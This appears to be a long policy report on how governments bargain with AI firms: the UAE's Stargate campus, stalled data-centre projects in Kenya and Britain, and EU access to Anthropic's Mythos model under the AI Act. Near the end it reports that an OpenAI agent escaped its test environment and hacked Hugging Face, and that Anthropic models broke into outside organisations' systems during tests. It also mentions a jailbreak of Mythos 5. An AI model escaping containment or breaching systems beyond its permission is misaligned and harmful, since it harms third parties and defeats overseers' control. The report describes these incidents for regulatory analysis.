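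In its deal with the United States, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and put money into Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). For every dollar it spent on the Abu Dhabi campus, it would invest another in American AI infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) quoted a source who expected $8 billion to $10 billion to go to each country.

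The matching promise may have cost the UAE little. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* notes that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was one of Stargate's four initial equity funders in January 2025, four months before the deal. The promise cost nothing if MGX would have invested anyway, but if the money could have earned two percentage points more elsewhere, matching $10 billion costs $200 million a year.

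Reports differ on what the deal promised ordinary residents. Axios wrote that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, for its entire population. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the UAE will be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide", letting people use the company's technology, but does not mention Plus or free subscriptions.

OpenAI's wording is more reliable. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so subscriptions for about 11 million residents would have been worth some $2.6 billion a year, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have left a gift of that size out of its announcement. People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, so the written promise added little. Wider use of the models has required further deals. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy,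 investment and public services.

### Who owns each part and who can switch it off

| Part | Owner | Can it leave the UAE? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | Khazna, a G42 company | No | The Emirati state |
| Chips in the Stargate cluster | Probably the American operators | Yes | The operators at once; the United States by blocking replacements and support |
| Chips that G42 buys | G42 | Yes | G42 at once; the United States by blocking replacements and support |
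| ChatGPT and the models behind it | OpenAI | They don't need to be there | OpenAI, or the United States by order |

OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would own the chips. The first American approvals, in October 2025, covered only American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 was still trying to convince Washington that it could safely own such chips itself. The operators therefore probably own the chips in the Stargate cluster.

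The Emirati government could cut the cluster's electricity within minutes, but it would lose the income and probably any further chips. If it seized the machines, it would have working chips but no support or new models from OpenAI. It could run open-weight models on the seized hardware until the hardware wore out or became obsolete.

OpenAI could stop serving Emirati users from California whether or not the cluster was running. The US government could order OpenAI to do so, as it showed in June 2026 with Anthropic's models. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) also describes a "soft kill switch", in which the provider slows its service or substitutes an older model. A host state might struggle to prove this had happened.

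If OpenAI keeps a model's trained parameters in Abu Dhabi, they will be on a site that an Emirati company owns, which gives the UAE an advantage over customers abroad. CSIS warns that hosting parameters abroad makes theft more likely. The UAE could hardly use that risk openly as leverage, because threatening to copy the parameters would give OpenAI good reason to remove them.

### American licences as a condition of every term

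An exporter that needs a licence must get the American government's consent to the buyer, the user and the use. Washington can therefore attach conditions to almost any part of the bargain, including parts the companies have already settled. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* found gaps in the governance and oversight of the Gulf deals. These gaps favour Washington, which can fill them later through licence conditions.

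Washington has added conditions since the deal. In April 2026 the State Department repeated its commitment to Emirati chip access, but "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 is testing a monitoring system that gives American partners a live view of how its clusters use American chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as tracking every job and every token, the small units of text that a model processes. This gives the home state information about the host's machines, whereas Botswana, as the host, spent decades trying to learn what De Beers knew about its diamonds. An American official called G42's offer voluntary, but G42 made it while it needed licences.

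The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, a year after the deal, according to the ambassador in Washington.

### The export designation of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category for trusted partners. The change allowed the Emirati government and approved companies to trade in some military goods, satellites and energy equipment without a licence.

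The US Bureau of Industry and Security normally doesn't enforce its licence requirement for the most advanced chips in A:5 countries. It kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of named recipients, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
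- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep their status after that, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the Bureau did not specify what becoming an American company means. In September, The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

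In the 1960s, Chile used its power over the mines to get 51 per cent of American companies' shares. In the UAE, it is the home state, the United States, that is pressing for ownership: it wants G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to put itself under American ownership. The pressure is limited because G42 can still apply for permission in the ordinary way. OpenAI and Oracle have their own approvals, which don't expire, so the deadline should affect G42's purchases more than the Stargate cluster.

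The new status was still a large gain for the UAE. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two relevant reasons for the change. The UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February, and had reaffirmed its matching investments.

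The Bureau rewarded military help and a promise of more Emirati money, whereas in Vernon's model a host state's terms improve because the investment can no longer leave. The Bureau issued the rule without notice or public comment, as American law allows for export controls, and could presumably withdraw it just as quickly.

### Progress and the strikes of 2026

OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the Stargate cluster and 4 per cent of the planned campus, to go live in 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for this first stage were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning, the testing before a site opens, was only beginning and that work on the next phase was starting. The project was therefore close to its target but had not clearly met it. The Emirati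 embassy's figure of 500 megawatts for 2026 looks out of reach.

The war with Iran has changed the plan for the rest. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's state media said the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence operations. Also in March, according to Gupta, Iran named eighteen technology companies as legitimate targets, including Stargate UAE's partners Nvidia and Oracle. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops.

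According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials are now likely to replace the single campus with a network of data centres across the country. They are considering underground halls, drone interceptors and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase will probably go ahead with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review.

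The strikes made hosting American companies more dangerous for the UAE and made the country less attractive to tenants. No contract with OpenAI can remove that danger. Brookings, writing from the American side, similarly argues that a host cannot guarantee a site's physical safety by agreement. Tenants can put their next chips in Texas, but Khazna cannot move its buildings. The war did strengthen the UAE's case in Washington, even as it weakened the country's position with the companies.

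Spreading the campus across several sites may also change later bargaining. Like Imperial Oil at Cold Lake, tenants could commit to one site at a time and threaten to refuse the next. The UAE could respond by offering each site to a different company.

### Whose money is sunk

In Vernon's model, the foreign firm sinks the money, but in Abu Dhabi much of the sunk money is Emirati. The Straits Times puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion. If the UAE spends $8 billion to $10 billion in the Gulf, as Axios' source expected, it pays for at most a third of the cluster. That would fit a split in which the host pays for the buildings and the operators pay for the chips, although neither report includes a breakdown. Brookings notes that some Nvidia chips are portable enough to smuggle, and an operator could ship them out openly.

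Suppose the UAE spends $10 billion on buildings and power supply and wants a 10 per cent return. Leaving aside running costs and wear, it will build only if it expects rent of at least $1 billion a year. Suppose also that, once built, the halls would bring in $300 million a year in their next-best use. The UAE would then be better off keeping its tenant at any rent above $300 million, so a tenant that could leave at little cost might push the rent down by up to $700 million a year. This is the hold-up problem from the first section with the roles reversed.

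The danger is smaller if other tenants would pay the full rent. In September 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing space on the campus, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. All five are now on the list of approved recipients. Libya gained from having twenty-one oil companies to play off against each other, and the UAE could gain in the same way from several tenants. This would be harder for the UAE because the American companies all answer to one government, and none seems to depend on Abu Dhabi as Occidental depended on Libyan oil.

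OpenAI and Oracle would also lose by leaving. They would have to find power and buildings elsewhere, and in the meantime the chips would lose value while earning no revenue. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's present demand. If the companies left, some of the generating capacity built for it could supply homes and factories instead.

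The matching investments also put Emirati money under American jurisdiction. In its dispute with Sri Lanka in the 1960s, Washington could only stop aid. The Bureau counts more than $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment in the United States, which gives Washington much more to threaten. The UAE may gain from this exposure, because it makes the country's promises about China more believable and chip exports safer for Washington.

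### The case for and against Emirati leverage

The UAE can offer capital, power and speed, a combination that AI companies find hard to get. In parts of the United States a grid connection can take years, and Brookings reports that some counties have temporarily banned new data centres. Khazna finished its first two buildings nineteen months after the deal. Frontier AI firms also need investors, and regional funds are reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to Lee.

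Brookings expects host states to gain leverage later if American companies put a large share of their computing abroad. Hosts could then use that dependence in diplomatic disputes, because moving would be expensive and slow. This is Vernon's argument applied to data centres. That dependence would require a campus much larger than 200 megawatts, or even 1 gigawatt, and most of OpenAI's planned data centres are in the United States.

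Investing in OpenAI would give the UAE another kind of influence. Emirati funds might gain inside information, as Botswana did from its shares in De Beers, but they would likewise bear part of the cost of any better terms the state won. A fund has the most leverage before it invests, because afterwards it holds a minority stake that it may not be able to sell quickly at a good price.

The UAE's best outside option in 2025 was China. ECFR's account suggests that fear of losing ground to Beijing helped persuade the second Trump administration to relax the controls. The UAE then gave up much of that option. G42 told CSIS it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. The Emirati ambassador has since said that the UAE is "not hedging."

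There is some reason to doubt this. CSIS reports that G42's Chinese holdings passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees, and that the state-owned telephone company e& still worked with Huawei. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner. These links may preserve an alternative, but each also gives Washington a reason to tighten its conditions.

The case against Emirati leverage seems stronger so far. The UAE could not replace American chips or OpenAI's models with anything as good, while the companies could find other sites, if more slowly. Neither the UAE nor OpenAI appears to have reopened the main terms to the other's disadvantage. Washington has changed them several times, sometimes in the UAE's favour, and the UAE has had more success bargaining as a military ally and investor than as the data centre's host. If G42 keeps its chips after the 6 April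 2027 deadline without giving up control, the UAE has more leverage over Washington than the record to date suggests.

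## Stalled data centres in Kenya and the United Kingdom

The UAE could pay for its own buildings, but Kenya and the United Kingdom relied on foreign firms to commit first. Microsoft, G42 and OpenAI all stopped before they had sunk much money. Histories of copper and oil mostly cover deals that produced a mine or a well and leave out projects that stalled like these, so they probably make host states look stronger than they were.

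### Kenya's geothermal plan

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 signed a letter of intent for a package of digital investments in Kenya. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Microsoft and G42 Set to Build Data Center in Kenya* (2024) reported that G42 would lead in arranging an initial $1 billion. The main project was a data centre that would run Microsoft's Azure cloud service for East Africa. It would be built at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi. The first phase would draw 100 megawatts, and the long-term goal was 1 gigawatt.

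The site was meant to open in May 2026, but construction had not begun. That month Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that the two firms wanted the government to promise to buy a fixed amount of computing every year. The government could not offer as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but a Kenyan official has given a similar account. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the state's investment agency, said G42 wanted state-backed guarantees for the full expansion. In allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), he objected that this would make taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment". The Treasury had already withheld approval in 2025, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*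 (2026).

### Whether Kenya had enough electricity

Ruto instead blamed a shortage of electricity, saying Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" to switch on this one data centre. Kenya Engineer's *Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report 2025* gives the capacity connected to the national grid, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* gives the record peak demand and Olkaria's current output.

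| | Megawatts | First phase (100 MW) as a share | Full goal (1,000 MW) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity on the grid, June 2025 | 3,192 | 3% | 31% |
| Record peak demand, January 2026 | 2,444 | 4% | 41% |
| Output of all the Olkaria plants | about 950 | 11% | 105% |

Ruto's remark is roughly right for the full gigawatt, which would have taken more power than all of Olkaria now produces. It is wrong for the first phase, as analysts pointed out in *Ruto's claim on data centre power consumption untrue* (Kamau, 2025). Even 100 megawatts would have caused some difficulty. Ruto has said that Kenya already cuts off some customers between 5 and 10 in the evening, when a data centre would still need power.

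Ruto also said that he learned how much power the project needed only after he came home from Washington. That is hard to believe, because two months before the trip he had watched G42 and a Kenyan company, EcoCloud, sign a memorandum for a geothermal data centre, and the Kenyan presidency's *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre* gave its size as 1 gigawatt. By 2026 he was using the stalled project to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme, and he faces an election in 2027.

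The promised $1 billion would not have paid for a gigawatt either. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is expected to cost about $30 billion, and at that rate $1 billion would pay for about 33 megawatts. Ordinary cloud servers cost less than AI chips, but the firms had clearly not financed the full goal. The dispute over payments better explains why the first stage never began, though the power shortage was a good reason to doubt the later ones.

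### How a guaranteed purchase ties the host

The firms had a commercial reason for their request. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that Kenyan businesses alone would not buy enough capacity to justify the site, and that lenders increasingly want guaranteed revenue from projects in riskier countries. A 2025 industry report put the total load of East Africa's working data centres at 30 megawatts, less than a third of what the first phase at Olkaria would have been.

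Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data centre must earn $200 million a year to cover its costs and repay its investors. Private customers will spend $90 million, so the government promises to buy capacity worth $110 million every year. If the ministries need only $50 million of it, the firms still collect their $200 million, but the government pays $60 million a year for idle machines, or $600 million over ten years.

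In Vernon's model, the finished plant gives the host bargaining power over the firm. A guarantee weakens that power because the firm can recover much of its money from the host's budget, whatever happens to the business. Breaking the promise would also hurt Kenya, because foreign lenders would treat a missed payment as a government default. Kennecott got similar protection from Chile's guarantee of its loans.

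Electricity companies often sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay a power station for an agreed amount of electricity whether or not they use it. Banks lend for the station because that income is secure. A government that signed such a contract for computing would take on more risk. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a price fixed for many years could soon be far too high, whereas electricity from a fifteen-year-old power station is as useful as electricity from a new one. A ministry would also struggle to resell spare cloud capacity, while an electricity company can sell its power to millions of households.

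There was still a case for some guarantee. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, some 85 per cent above the world average, and a large new supplier might have lowered that price. Kenya could have promised, at little cost, to buy roughly what its ministries would have used anyway. But demand for Azure depends heavily on Microsoft's own prices and sales effort, so Microsoft was better placed than the Kenyan Treasury to bear the risk of low demand.

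Kenya offered other help, proposing cheaper electricity outside peak hours and rules that would let a data centre buy power directly from a private producer over the state's lines. These measures would have cut the project's costs without bringing it customers.

### OpenAI's plans in Britain

In Kenya the firms wanted the state to be the buyer, whereas in Britain the buyer was to be OpenAI, which promised very little. In July 2025 it signed a memorandum with the British government on AI in public services, computing capacity in Britain and security research. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* notes that OpenAI was careful to call its commitments non-binding.

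The data-centre project followed in September, during Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) named Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre builder, as its partners. The project would use several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, meaning that it would consider buying their computing capacity. It wanted to run its models on British soil for customers who need that for legal reasons, such as public services, banks and national security agencies.

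If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 8,000 chips would draw 16 megawatts and 31,000 would draw 62 megawatts. Even the larger figure is about a sixteenth of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment.

### Why OpenAI paused

Energy prices probably mattered, but they were probably not decisive. If British electricity cost 20 cents a kilowatt-hour more than electricity elsewhere, each chip would cost an extra 40 cents an hour to run, about 5 per cent of the world average rent for an H100, which was $7.32 an hour. Large buyers pay much less than that average, so the true share is higher, perhaps 10 per cent or more. That would be a good reason to build elsewhere first, but not to abandon a site that OpenAI needed.

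The complaint about regulation chiefly concerned copyright, according to Computer Weekly. The government had initially been set to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work without permission. Musicians and other artists, led by Elton John and Dua Lipa, campaigned against this, and in late March 2026 the government adopted an interim position that did not allow such training. OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks later. But OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run models, and rules on training matter much less for that. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the explanation "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright problems.

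OpenAI was also trying to cut spending before it listed its shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) put the pause in that context, and Capacity's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had pushed back several other large projects in the same week. British rules cannot explain delays in other countries. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, also mentioned the listing, as well as fragile supplies of advanced chips and doubts about how soon AI will pay off. He thought OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support.

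The project had hardly begun. Computer Weekly found no planning application for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. OpenAI therefore gave up very little by pausing. The listing and the wider cuts seem the most likely main cause of the pause, and the British government controlled neither.

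### Where the projects stand in late 2026

Kenyan officials deny that the Olkaria project is over. John Tanui, the senior civil servant at the information ministry, said in May that talks were continuing, and Bloomberg's sources thought the firms might settle for a smaller project. By August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) was calling the Olkaria project suspended, and Global Finance describes it as abandoned.

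In September Microsoft put an executive with a background in government relations in charge of East Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called Kenya its "most stalled African project". Microsoft may have hoped the appointment would revive the talks. A month later, however, it told staff it was closing engineering operations at its Nairobi development centre, according to Whitehead's *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (2026).

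Stargate UK still appears to be on hold. OpenAI says it is adding staff in Britain and carrying out its memorandum with the government on AI in public services.

A separate British project lost its main customer in October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from a 2025 agreement to lease capacity at Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, northeast of London. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, wrote that the site would not get grid power until the 2030s and that Nscale remained committed to it. This makes OpenAI's worries about energy more believable, although a late grid connection is a different problem from expensive electricity in the north-east of England.

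### What each government could threaten or offer

Kenya had little leverage over Microsoft. The company adds about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity worldwide every three months, so the first phase at Olkaria equalled about nine days of that growth. Microsoft could also build elsewhere, and in April 2026 it announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, where private demand is larger.

Kenya could have tried to play on American fears of China. Washington wanted to counter Chinese influence in East Africa, and Huawei is expanding in Kenya with Safaricom, the country's largest telephone company. But the Biden administration, which had arranged the deal, left office well before the talks failed.

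Kenya still has suppliers after refusing the guarantee. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reported in November 2026 that Oracle was close to opening a cloud region in Nairobi, in a data centre run by the local company iXAfrica. EcoCloud is still discussing a 60-megawatt project. Both projects are much smaller than a gigawatt at Olkaria, but Kenya's ministries can probably get the cloud services they need without promising to buy them for ten years.

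Britain had more to bargain with than Kenya. OpenAI counts it among its top five markets for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. The government could hardly threaten to shut OpenAI out, since British firms and universities already rely on its products. But it could have made the spread of ChatGPT through public services conditional on the data centre going ahead. Because the two were not linked, OpenAI was able to pause the data centre, which would cost it money, and keep the public-service work that brings it customers.

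Ministers could also have offered concessions to meet either of OpenAI's two stated conditions. Taxpayers or other users would have had to pay for cheaper electricity, and a copyright exemption would have meant another fight with the creative industries for a 16-megawatt first stage. If McCluggage was right that OpenAI wanted to put pressure on ministers, it was asking a lot for a small project.

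### Whether the announcements weakened their hands

Tech Labari's *Kenya's $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls* quotes Ruto later recalling the signing in Washington, where he says the two sides signed, he heard of the billion dollars, and "We clapped." He had taken the credit before the parties had settled who would guarantee the revenue. A government in that position has a reason to accept poor terms, because voters will see a collapse as its failure. Microsoft had much less at stake in the region.

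Yet Kenya did not accept poor terms. The Treasury held out for more than a year after the ceremony, so the publicity cannot have weakened Kenya's position much. It seems mainly to have made officials less willing to admit problems. In May 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was still denying that the project had stalled.

Besides Stargate UK, the British government had publicly committed to a target of 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, which Computer Weekly considers out of reach. Ministers need projects to count towards it, and developers know this, so they can ask the government for more.

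An announcement can help a government if it contains promises the firm would be embarrassed to break. Microsoft and G42 had signed only a letter of intent, and OpenAI had said only that it would explore a purchase of "up to" 8,000 chips. Neither gave the government a date or a sum that it could publicly accuse the firm of missing.

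## European Union and British access to frontier models

A government can test a model that runs in another country, so it can ask for access without hosting a data centre. In 2026 the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom both wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The EU had a law that would soon let it demand access, while the United Kingdom depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The United Kingdom got access in April, but the EU had to wait until September.

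### From the unveiling to the June offer

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because, the company said, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Selected organisations could use it to repair their own systems under Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the scheme covered 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also had access.

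No EU institution got access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found weaknesses in systems that European banks and governments rely on. They wanted to use it to defend those systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also wanted to know how dangerous the model was, which a regulator could assess without giving banks access.

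In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, asking her to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the Commission's AI Office, told the committee that her talks with Anthropic had not led to access.

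Around 11 May George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to OpenAI's own model for finding security flaws. In a Reuters report carried by the American radio station KFGO, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, whereas the talks with Anthropic were good but had not reached that stage.

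Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to meet Anthropic. Over the following weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The offer left the terms open. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. They were also negotiating how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An agency that uses a foreign company's model on its own networks may reveal their weaknesses to that company, so the EU had its own reason to take time over the terms.

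### The American order of 12 June

Twelve days after the offer, the United States issued the directive against foreign users that made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions. The order applied even to Anthropic employees outside the United States.

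The American government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company got the controls lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the government more early access. The home state therefore used an export control to get model access for itself in less than three weeks.

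On 26 June Washington let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), and on 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions. Fable 5 returned to general sale, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. Reports differ on whether Washington or Anthropic was responsible for that limit. On 1 July the Commission said that the offer to ENISA had not yet "materialized in effective access" and that it would intensify its talks with Anthropic (MLex, 2026, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*).

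### ENISA begins testing

On 10 September, 156 days after the April announcement, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes him crediting "constructive engagement" with the company.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | 54 | No offer from Anthropic |
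| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | Terms of secure access |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | American order |
| 30 June to 2 August | 33 | Unsettled terms, before the EU had enforcement powers |
| 2 August to 10 September | 39 | Unsettled terms, after the EU had enforcement powers |

The American order directly accounts for only 18 of those days. About a third of the wait came before Anthropic had offered anything.

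ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to selected partners on 1 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA received, and a version with different safeguards could give different results. OpenAI moved much faster. According to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September.

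The harm from the delay is uncertain. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less sophisticated models. Sioli was more worried, because she expected other models to gain the same abilities soon. The AI Security Institute has since found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar skills would have appeared between August and November 2026, and anyone with enough compute could have run it. The EU's defenders would then have had little or no head start on attackers.

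### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains these enforcement powers, which the AI Office exercises for the Commission.

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, including technical documentation and summaries of the training data.
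- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the information is not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, meaning a danger of harm on a large scale. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model and its source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require a firm to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the firm withdraw it. If the firm offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
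- Under Article 101 it can fine a firm up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A firm with annual sales of €40 billion, including €6 billion in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, or about ten weeks of its EU sales. A one-in-four chance of that fine is an expected cost of €300 million, which is surely more than it costs to let an agency test a model. The fine is therefore large enough to settle an ordinary disagreement. It would not have helped in June, because Anthropic would have had to break American law to comply.

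Forcing a firm to withdraw a model is a heavier threat, but it would also take the model away from European companies that use it. India was in a similar position when it could not press Vodafone Idea for its full debt.

The threat has no force if the firm doesn't sell the model in the EU, and after June Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The duties apply to models that firms place on the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, so Anthropic could argue that they didn't cover Mythos 5. The Commission could reply that Fable 5 is on general sale and is the same underlying model. Neither side seems to have tested these arguments in public.

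The powers also do not cover what the finance ministers wanted. The Commission can demand access to check whether a firm is meeting its duties or whether its model poses a systemic risk, but none of the four articles entitles European banks or agencies to use a model to repair their own software. ENISA's defensive access therefore seems to rest on an agreement with Anthropic, although The Next Web treated it as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work.

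The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with firms the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. The detailed rules for evaluations, including how firms must provide access and how the Commission picks its experts, took effect only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluation under Article 92 is therefore very unlikely to have produced ENISA's access a month later.

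Staffing is another limit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Next Web put the enforcement team at 36 people when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts that it appointed in June.

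### Information that firms must hand over

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The enforcement team has roughly the same number of members.

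Two incidents that summer gave the Office more to ask about. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to Foo (2026), and later handed over documents voluntarily.

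The AI Office decided that these documents were not enough. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent formal requests to both companies. According to Virkkunen's account in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether firms test their models in environments the models cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

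By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the new questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither company's answers appear to be public.

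The law made the most visible difference when the companies' voluntary documents fell short, because the Commission could then demand more under threat of a fine. Botswana had no such power over De Beers and had to bargain for information.

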